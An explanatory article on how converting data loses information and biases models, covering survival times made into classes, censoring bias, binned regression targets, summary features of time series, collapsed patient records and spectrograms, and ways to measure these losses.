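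*Assessment of Immunological Features in Muscle-Invasive Bladder Cancer Prognosis Using Ensemble Learning* turned survival into a five-year class and excluded the 19% of patients who had died of something else before then. It argues that the exclusion introduces no bias because patients dropped out at random times. The example of the two hospitals shows that random timing isn't enough. Hospital B's withdrawal had nothing to do with anyone's health, but dropping its surviving patients still raised the estimated risk from 40% to 50%.

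### How large the errors are in practice

In *An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up*, Reps, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2021) used the records of 86,360 US patients treated for depression to measure how losing patients to follow-up affects the prediction of nausea within three years. They filled in missing outcomes with a model's predictions, so that every patient had an outcome, and then simulated patients dropping out.

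The table shows the results when about half of the training patients left. The score is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Treatment of patients who leave | Patients leave at random | The sickest leave |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, with no event recorded after they leave | 0.688 | 0.677 |
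| Drop all of them | 0.697 | 0.676 |
| Drop only those without an event so far | 0.691 | 0.607 |
| Keep, and use a Cox model | 0.688 | 0.681 |

When patients left at random, the choice hardly affected the ranking. When the sickest left, dropping only the patients who left without an event clearly worsened it. The model trained this way scored 0.837 on its own training data, so anyone who tested it on data prepared the same way would have thought it the best of the four. Reps and colleagues explain that it had partly learned to predict who leaves.

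A model can rank patients well and still give wrong probabilities. Keeping all patients led it to underestimate risks slightly, and dropping only those who left without an event led it to overestimate them substantially. These errors went in the same directions as in the hospital example. Dropping everyone who left gave generally accurate probabilities, but on real data it did worse for outcomes such as heart attacks, which can themselves cause a patient to disappear from the records.

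Evaluation scores can also hide this bias. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) compares two networks that predict when customers of a music streaming service will cancel. One is a survival network. The other works as a set of classifiers, one for each point in time, and leaves out customers whose follow-up has ended by then. The classifiers tend to predict too many cancellations, and more so at later times. Yet at those later times they scored better on a standard measure, the Brier score weighted for censoring. More careful weights removed most, but not all, of this advantage.

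In the hospital example, the only known outcomes from hospital B at five years are deaths. If the weights don't correct for this, a model that predicts death for everyone there gets a perfect score on the patients whose outcomes are known. Kvamme and Borgan propose evaluating the model at each point in time only on people whose planned follow-up reaches it, whether or not they had the event. Here that would mean using hospital A alone. Their method requires knowing when everyone's follow-up would have ended, including for those who died.

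The consequences can affect individual patients. The University of Manchester's *revolutionary algorithms underestimate risk to patients* describes a comparison of machine-learning models with QRISK, a British calculator for the risk of heart attack and stroke. Of 223,815 patients with a QRISK risk above 7.5%, 57.8% fell below that level with the machine-learning models. Health Exec's *Machine learning models about as trustworthy as conventional means for risk prediction* quotes the researchers' finding that models which ignored censoring "substantially underestimated risk". Censoring may not explain the whole gap, because QRISK isn't the true risk and the models differed in other ways, but counting people as healthy when they leave follow-up would be expected to lower the estimates.

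### What weighting costs

Weighting removes the bias but doesn't recover the discarded times. *A jackknife approach to estimate the prediction uncertainty from binary classifiers* (Jahn-Eimermacher, Klein and Grieser, 2025) compared a weighted logistic regression with a survival model on simulated groups of 1,000 patients. For a patient with a 35% chance of surviving, both models' predictions were correct on average. When a quarter of the patients had no label, the standard error of the prediction was 0.0316 for the logistic regression and 0.0241 for the survival model. When half had no label, the standard errors were 0.0444 and 0.0278.

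Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the classifier's larger standard errors are equivalent to discarding about 42% of the patients in one case and 61% in the other. This comparison favors the survival model, because the simulated data followed exactly the formula that the model assumes. On 9,707 German kidney transplants, where no formula is guaranteed to hold, the loss was smaller, equivalent to about a third of the data. The predicted four-year survival of a typical patient was 87.1% with a Cox model and 86.7% with the weighted classifier.

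Losing detail by turning survival times into classes may be acceptable. Jahn-Eimermacher and colleagues point out that popular machine-learning libraries support classification and regression but not survival times, and that some registries record events only once a year. But more flexible classifiers need more data. With 1,000 patients and half the labels missing, weighted gradient boosting predicted, on average, a 26.9% chance of survival for a patient whose true chance was 24.8%.

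### When classes improve numerical predictions

Turning numbers into classes did harm or, at best, little harm in the cases above, but many researchers have found that neural networks predict numbers better when they train on classes. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* traces this work from Imani and White's histogram loss in 2018 to Farebrother and colleagues, who extended it to more complex problems in 2024.

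 The method divides the range of prices into many bins and trains the network to predict a probability for each. It doesn't simply mark the correct bin. It places a normal curve with a chosen width σ over the true value y and gives each bin the part of the curve that lies inside it. In symbols, for a bin from l to l + w,

p = Φ((l + w − y) / σ) − Φ((l − y) / σ)

The network learns to match these probabilities, and its numerical prediction is the average of the bin centres, weighted by the predicted probabilities. *From Regression to Classification* (2025) predicts molecular energies this way.

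If a house is worth 480,000, the bins are 100,000 wide and σ is 50,000, the label assigns about 5%, 60%, 34% and 1% to the bins centred on 350,000, 450,000, 550,000 and 650,000. The weighted average of these centres is about 480,000, so the price can still be recovered from the label despite the wide bins. If the label recorded only the correct bin, the best estimate would be its centre, 450,000.

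The smoothing also reduces the penalty for answers in neighbouring bins. Without it, an answer one bin away is penalised as much as an answer ten bins away. *Error Aware Distribution Prediction for Lightweight Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) trained networks to reproduce scientific data using 256 bins and found that unsmoothed labels alone can lead to speckled noise in the output. The shape of the smoothing also matters. According to *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025), Imani and White found that some other distributions gave worse results than ordinary regression.

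Even without smoothing, more groups preserve much more than two. If equal-sized groups replace a normally distributed quantity and each group counts as its average, these shares of the explained variance survive:

| Number of groups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance kept | 64% | 79% | 86% | 90% | 96% |

This fits Altman and Royston's remark that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups. It depends on keeping the groups in order and turning them back into numbers, which a plain classifier doesn't do.

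This is consistent with the data-processing inequality. The bins add no information about the price, so any improvement must come from the network learning more of the information already in the data.

Estimates of that improvement vary widely. *Building Bridges between Regression, Clustering, and Classification* (2025) reports an average gain of 25% over ordinary squared-error training for a method that learns its own encoding of the numbers. Rudenko, Bulgakov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression*, found much less improvement. They carefully tuned 18 training objectives and compared them on 41 tabular datasets, and most didn't consistently beat squared error. They tested a learned encoding, but it wasn't one of the three objectives that stood out.

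Smoothed bins stood out on a simple network, but their gains were small and less reliable on more advanced ones. Quantile loss, which trains the network to predict values such as the price that 10% of similar houses fall below, uses no bins and was more consistent. The table shows the median reduction in error compared with squared-error training, and on how many of the 41 datasets each objective was clearly better or worse.

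| Network | Smoothed bins | Better / worse | Quantile loss | Better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP (simple network) | 0.65% | 19 / 5 | 0.55% | 21 / 5 |
| TabPack | 0.06% | 8 / 13 | 0.46% | 18 / 2 |
| RealMLP | 0.12% | 13 / 11 | 0.40% | 20 / 5 |
| TabM | 0.54% | 17 / 5 | 0.58% | 20 / 5 |

Quantile loss does about as well or better, so the benefit probably comes from learning a whole range of possible values rather than from the classes themselves. For tables, at least, the gain is too small to justify converting numbers to classes.

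A network trained on bins also gives the user a choice of what to explain, and the obvious choice is a bad one. Suppose a sea view changes the predicted probabilities of three bins as follows:

| Bin centre | Without the view | With the view | Change | Change × bin centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350,000 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −52,500 |
| 450,000 | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.25 | −112,500 |
| 550,000 | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 | +220,000 |

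In an explanation of the middle bin's score, the view would appear as evidence against that bin, although it makes the house more expensive. The last column sums to +55,000 euros, the view's effect on the predicted price. SHAP and integrated gradients can explain the predicted price directly, so the user gets an answer in euros even though the network was trained on classes.

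## What is lost when signals and records become tables or images

Analysts can also keep the same question and convert the input. They can reduce a heart recording to a row of statistics, which SHAP treats as ordinary tabular data, or turn it into a picture for an image explainer. The data-processing inequality applies here too, so a summary of the input can't contain more information about the answer than the original. A Fourier transform is exactly reversible, but the three conversions below usually lose information permanently.

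| Conversion | What goes in | What the software computes | What comes out | What nobody can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary features | A signal, such as 500 measurements | Mean, variance, autocorrelation and so on | One row of perhaps 22 numbers | When things happened |
| Collapsed record | A patient's dated visits | Averages, extremes, latest values, counts | One row per patient | The order and spacing of the visits |
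| Picture | A signal | The strength of each frequency over time, or a drawn line | A grid of pixels | Some of the timing, and detail finer than a pixel |

### Summary features

Suppose a sensor on one machine reads 2, 3, 5 and 10 degrees above normal in successive hours, and a sensor on another reads 10, 5, 3 and 2. The first machine is overheating and the second is cooling down. Both series have a mean of 5 and a variance of 9.5. They also have the same autocorrelation, which measures how closely a series resembles a delayed copy of itself. For a delay of one step, it is

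[(−3)(−2) + (−2)(0) + (0)(5)] / 38 = 0.16

The numbers in round brackets are distances from the mean, and 38 is the sum of their squares. Reversing the series doesn't change which pairs are multiplied, so it doesn't change the result for any delay. A table with these three columns has identical rows for the two machines, so no model trained on it can distinguish them.

Adding the slope of a fitted line solves this, because it is +2.6 for one machine and −2.6 for the other, but someone has to think of adding it. Henderson and Fulcher (2026), in *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks*, compared six open-source feature sets on 124 datasets. On one dataset, where the classes differ mainly in their trend, the Kats set, which has no feature for the slope, reached 65.7% accuracy, while the other five averaged 98.1%. On another, where the classes differ in the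 order and direction of two steps, Kats reached 55.1%, against 87.8% for the others.

Ntekouli and colleagues point out that explanations computed after a transformation refer to the transformed features. If a short burst of vibration raises the variance, SHAP can attribute a prediction to the variance but can't locate the burst in the signal.

Summary features are also harder to remove, because they depend on each other. If SHAP replaces the first machine's maximum of 10 with a 4 from another row, the maximum falls below the mean, which is impossible in any series. Large feature sets also contain duplicates. In tsfresh, 400 of the 783 features describe 100 frequencies in four ways each, so the credit for one frequency can be spread over four columns.

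One way to avoid the impossible rows is to treat the conversion as part of the model. The software alters a stretch of the signal, recomputes every feature and runs the model on the new row. The attributions then apply to stretches of the signal, and every row comes from a mathematically possible series. The user still has to choose the replacement values, and the model can't use anything that the features leave out.

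### Accuracy with features and with raw series

*Bake off redux* (2023) compared the main types of time series classifier on 112 datasets from the UCR archive, splitting each dataset into training and test data in 30 different ways.

| Classifier | What it uses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour with time warping | Raw series | 75.6% |
| catch22 with a random forest | 22 summary features | 79.5% |
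| tsfresh with a random forest | A selection from almost 800 features | 79.9% |
| ResNet | Raw series | 83.3% |
| FreshPRINCE | All the tsfresh features | 85.5% |
| QUANT | Summaries of many intervals | 86.7% |
| H-InceptionTime | Raw series | 87.6% |
| MultiROCKET-Hydra | Outputs of thousands of random filters | 88.4% |
| HIVE-COTE 2 | Several representations combined | 89.1% |

Access to the raw series clearly doesn't guarantee better results. FreshPRINCE beat ResNet on average, and even catch22 beat the nearest-neighbour method that was once the standard. (The makers of catch22 picked its features partly by their performance on UCR datasets, which may flatter it.)

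The choice of classifier matters as much as the conversion. FreshPRINCE scores 5.6 points higher than the other entry that uses tsfresh features, because it skips feature selection and uses a different kind of forest. The estimated loss from using summary features instead of HIVE-COTE 2 is therefore 9.2 points with the weaker classifier and 3.6 with the stronger one. On 30 newer datasets, FreshPRINCE was in the top group of methods, which did not differ significantly in accuracy, although differences are harder to detect with so few datasets.

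The distinction between tables and raw series is also unclear. MultiROCKET turns each series into about 50,000 numbers and trains a linear classifier on them, so it too uses a table. It loses little accuracy because the table is so large, but a person can't interpret a column such as "share of positive outputs from filter 4,113".

Raw-series models have improved since. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked 21 methods on 128 UCR datasets in *From Retrieval to Recognition*. Their best model, a pretrained network that also looks up similar training examples, had an average rank of 3.01, ahead of HIVE-COTE 2 at 5.16 and MultiROCKET-Hydra at 6.27. Ranks don't show how large the gaps in performance are. The comparison also included no summary features, and Henderson and Fulcher's included no raw-series models, so the two studies can't be combined to update the 3.6 points.

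Summary features look more competitive against pretrained networks that users don't retrain. *Reverso* (2026) reports 79% to 81% accuracy on the UCR archive for a random forest trained on the internal vectors of three such networks. A random forest trained on the catch22 features reaches a similar 79.5%, though the datasets and splits differ slightly. Unlike the entries of those vectors, the 22 features have definitions that people can look up.

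Even the simplest table can do well. Liu and colleagues also used 30 further datasets to test a random forest that treated each time step as a column. Its average rank of 5.80 matched that of a forest using vectors from Mantis, a network pretrained for classifying time series. Turning time steps into columns discards no values, but the forest has no information about which columns are neighbours.

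Small feature sets are often enough. Henderson and Fulcher found no significant difference in 85.3% of their comparisons between two feature sets. The tsfresh set beat catch22 on 48 of the 124 datasets and tied on nearly all the rest.

Some datasets can be classified using very little information from the signal. In *Never a Dull Moment*, Henderson, Bryant and Fulcher (2023) used only each series' mean and standard deviation, which ignore order. A linear classifier with these two features beat chance on 69 of 128 datasets and made no mistakes on two. One of those two records the hand movements of a younger and an older actor. The younger actor was apparently shorter, with a shorter arm, so the average hand position was enough to tell them apart. The classifier could fail if the camera were moved. Reducing the series to summary features helps here, because an explanation that attributes the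 prediction to average position makes this shortcut obvious, while a heatmap over the whole movement might not.

### A patient's visits in one row

*Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022) describes electronic health records as the main source of tabular data in clinics, although the records span multiple visits over time. A table with one row per patient requires collapsing each patient's visits into a single row.

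Suppose two patients have four blood tests each for creatinine, and both start a new drug between the second and third tests.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 (on the drug) | Test 4 (on the drug) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 80 | 100 | 180 | 120 |
| Patient B | 100 | 180 | 80 | 120 |

A typical row would show four tests, with an average of 120, a highest value of 180 and a latest value of 120, and that the patient took the drug. Both patients would have this same row. But patient A's kidneys got worse after the drug, which might have caused the problem, while patient B's had already recovered by the first test taken while on the drug.

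An explanation of a model trained on such rows can assign importance to "highest creatinine" and "took the drug" separately, but it can't show that one followed the other. It also can't show how fast a value rose, how long a problem lasted, or whether a test came before or after an operation.

Reducing dated test results to one row per patient can lower a model's accuracy, depending on the outcome it predicts. Suppose all patients have identical rows, but half have one sequence of test results and half have another, and only the first group develops kidney damage. A model that sees only the rows can't do better than 50%, while a model that sees the dated results could reach 100%. If the damage depends only on the latest result and the row includes it, no accuracy is lost.

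Adding general-purpose time series features doesn't necessarily restore the dates. *Beyond Mean Frametime* (2026) explains that catch22 ignores timestamps and treats every series as evenly spaced. A rise over two days and the same rise over two years therefore produce identical features. A better solution is a column designed for the question, such as "highest creatinine since starting the drug", which is 180 for patient A and 120 for patient B. A doctor can use an explanation that credits this column.

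Another option is to give every visit its own row and repeat the patient's outcome in each row. This keeps the individual values, but the model treats the visits as unrelated, and patients with many visits count more.

Collapsing a record into a table row can also add misleading information. Patients who die early have fewer visits, so if the rows summarise whole records, a model can learn that few visits predict death. An explanation would correctly show that the model relies on the total number of visits, but this total isn't known when a doctor needs the prediction. Cutting every record off at the time of the prediction prevents this.

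Henderson and colleagues showed that describing signals in more detail can make classification less accurate. They classified 166 people, 48 of them with schizophrenia, from recordings of activity in 82 brain regions. With only the mean and standard deviation for each region, the average accuracy over the two groups was 67.5%. Adding the catch22 features, which describe how the activity changes over time, lowered it to 63.6%.

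The larger table contains every column of the smaller one, so it has at least as much information. The likely problem is that 166 people are too few to learn from 1,968 columns. The test shows that extra detail about timing is useful only with enough patients to learn from. It compares two summaries of a recording, so it doesn't show what a model of the full recordings could achieve.

### Signals as pictures

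A spectrogram shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. Suppose a 10-second heart recording has 1,000 measurements per second. The software cuts it into overlapping windows of 200 measurements, starting a new one every 100. For each window, it computes the strength of 101 frequencies from 0 to 500 Hz. It then draws the resulting grid of 99 × 101 = 9,999 numbers as bright and dark pixels.

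The grid has almost as many numbers as the recording, but it leaves out where in its cycle each wave starts. Suppose a window contains a click of size 1 and, 0.05 seconds later, a softer click of size a. If the software weights all measurements in the window equally, the squared strength at frequency f is

1 + a² + 2a × cos(2πf × 0.05)

Swapping the loud and soft clicks gives the same formula, so this column of the picture can't show which came first. A neighbouring window that contains only one of the clicks can show their order. Overlapping windows therefore preserve much more of the timing than separate ones.

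A highlighted pixel corresponds to a stretch of the signal and a band of frequencies, but not to a single instant. In this example, the 40th column covers 3.9 to 4.1 seconds, and the rows are 5 Hz apart. One-second windows would separate frequencies 1 Hz apart, but each column would cover one second.

Image explainers also rely on assumptions about photos that don't hold for spectrograms. Neighbouring columns of a spectrogram share half their measurements and must be consistent with each other, so greying out a patch may leave a picture that doesn't correspond to any possible signal. And while an object in a photo stays the same object when it is moved up, moving a pattern up in a spectrogram raises its pitch.

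Plotting the 10,000 measurements as a line in an image 224 pixels wide puts about 45 of them into each column of pixels, where they merge into one vertical stroke. A highlighted part of the line can therefore be traced back only to a group of about 45 measurements. A highlighted blank area is harder to interpret, since it may mean that the line's absence there mattered. The plot also loses the scale if the axis stretches to fit each series, so 2, 3, 5, 10 looks the same as 20, 30, 50, 100.

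Image-style processing doesn't always improve accuracy. TimesNet folds a series into a two-dimensional grid and applies filters like those in image networks. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, its average rank was 17.11 out of 21, against 9.41 for InceptionTime, which works on the series directly. Folding only rearranges the values, so the poor result must come from the network or its training. The result is also weak evidence about spectrograms, which keep different information.

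Explanations can still improve after such a conversion, as they did with the image network in Ismail and colleagues' artificial tests. The image there was the table of values itself, so each pixel corresponded to a single measurement.

For spectrograms and plots, one can treat the conversion from signal to picture as part of the model, altering the signal itself and redrawing the picture each time. The network then receives only pictures of actual signals, and the attributions apply to the signal.

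### Codes that lead back to the signal

*EXCODER* (Hahn, Königsfeld et al., 2026) converts a signal into a short sequence of codes. An autoencoder learns a limited set of codes, each standing for a typical pattern, and replaces every stretch of 25 time steps with one of them. A classifier then learns from the codes. When an explanation highlights a code, the user can look up the 25 steps of the original signal that it replaced.

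When a signal of 250 measurements is converted into ten codes, each code covers 25 measurements. If two stretches get the same code, any difference between them is lost, such as a slightly higher peak in one. An explanation based on the codes also can't pick out any part of the signal shorter than 25 measurements.

The codes also offer a simple way to remove a feature. Hahn and colleagues add an "unknown" code and randomly insert it during training, so the classifier learns to handle missing stretches. This works less well for integrated gradients because its baseline consists entirely of unknown codes. Only 10% or 15% of the codes were unknown during training, so the classifier was hardly ever trained on such an input.

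Explanations were tested on data from welding, a milling machine and heartbeats. The table shows how much lower the average F1 score was after removing the top-ranked features than after removing random ones. Each figure is for the best combination of model and explanation method.

| Data | Raw signal | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Milling machine | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Heartbeats | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Welding | 0.25 | 0.16 |

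The codes did better on one dataset and worse on two. The comparison isn't exact, because the models differ and zeros were used as replacements in the raw signals.

Different explanation methods agreed more about the codes than about the raw signal. On heartbeats, the average similarity between their attributions was 0.90 for the best model using codes and at most 0.71 for models using the raw signal. Part of this difference may come from having fewer, longer features, since averaging over 25 steps removes noise. Averaging the raw-signal attributions over the same 25-step stretches first would make the comparison fairer.

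Hahn and colleagues also check whether highlighted patterns are typical of their class. If 50 training signals have the highlighted codes in the same place and 45 of them belong to the same class as the signal being explained, the score is 90%. LIME did best on this measure, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

The paper reports that the codes preserve classification performance, but its main results show F1 scores averaged over increasing amounts of random removal instead of plain accuracy. This makes it hard to judge how much performance is lost in the conversion.

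### Measuring the cost of a conversion

Users can measure the cost on their own data:

1. Split the data before converting anything, and use the same split for both forms. All visits of one patient belong on the same side. Feature selection, rescaling and the learning of codes may use only the training data.
2. Train several good models on each form, with equal effort spent on tuning. Include a very simple one, such as a linear model of the mean and standard deviation.
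3. Compare accuracy on the held-out data, and repeat this with many different splits.
4. Check that the model being explained is the one in use.

The third step needs some care because the splits share most of their data, so their results aren't independent. Henderson and Fulcher use a corrected t-test for this:

t = d / √[(1/n + n_test/n_train) × s²]

Here d is the average difference in accuracy, n is the number of splits, s² is the variance of the differences, and n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training sets. Suppose raw signals beat summary features by an average of 2 points over 30 splits, with a standard deviation of 3 points and 30% of the data used for testing. An ordinary t-test gives a t-value of 3.7, which looks like clear evidence that raw signals are better, but the corrected value is 1.0, which is too small to be evidence of a difference.

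That doesn't prove the conversion loses nothing. The 95% range for the difference runs from about −2 to +6 points, so the summary features could still lower performance by 6 points. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use, and it is best to set a limit before seeing the results.

The fourth step matters most when an organisation uses a second model, trained on a table, to explain its raw-signal model's decisions. Even if both are 90% accurate on a yes-or-no question, they can disagree on up to 20% of cases, so the user should check that they agree on the case in question. The next check is to change the signal in the way the explanation suggests. For example, if the explanation is high variance, the user can smooth the signal and see whether the raw-signal model's prediction changes.
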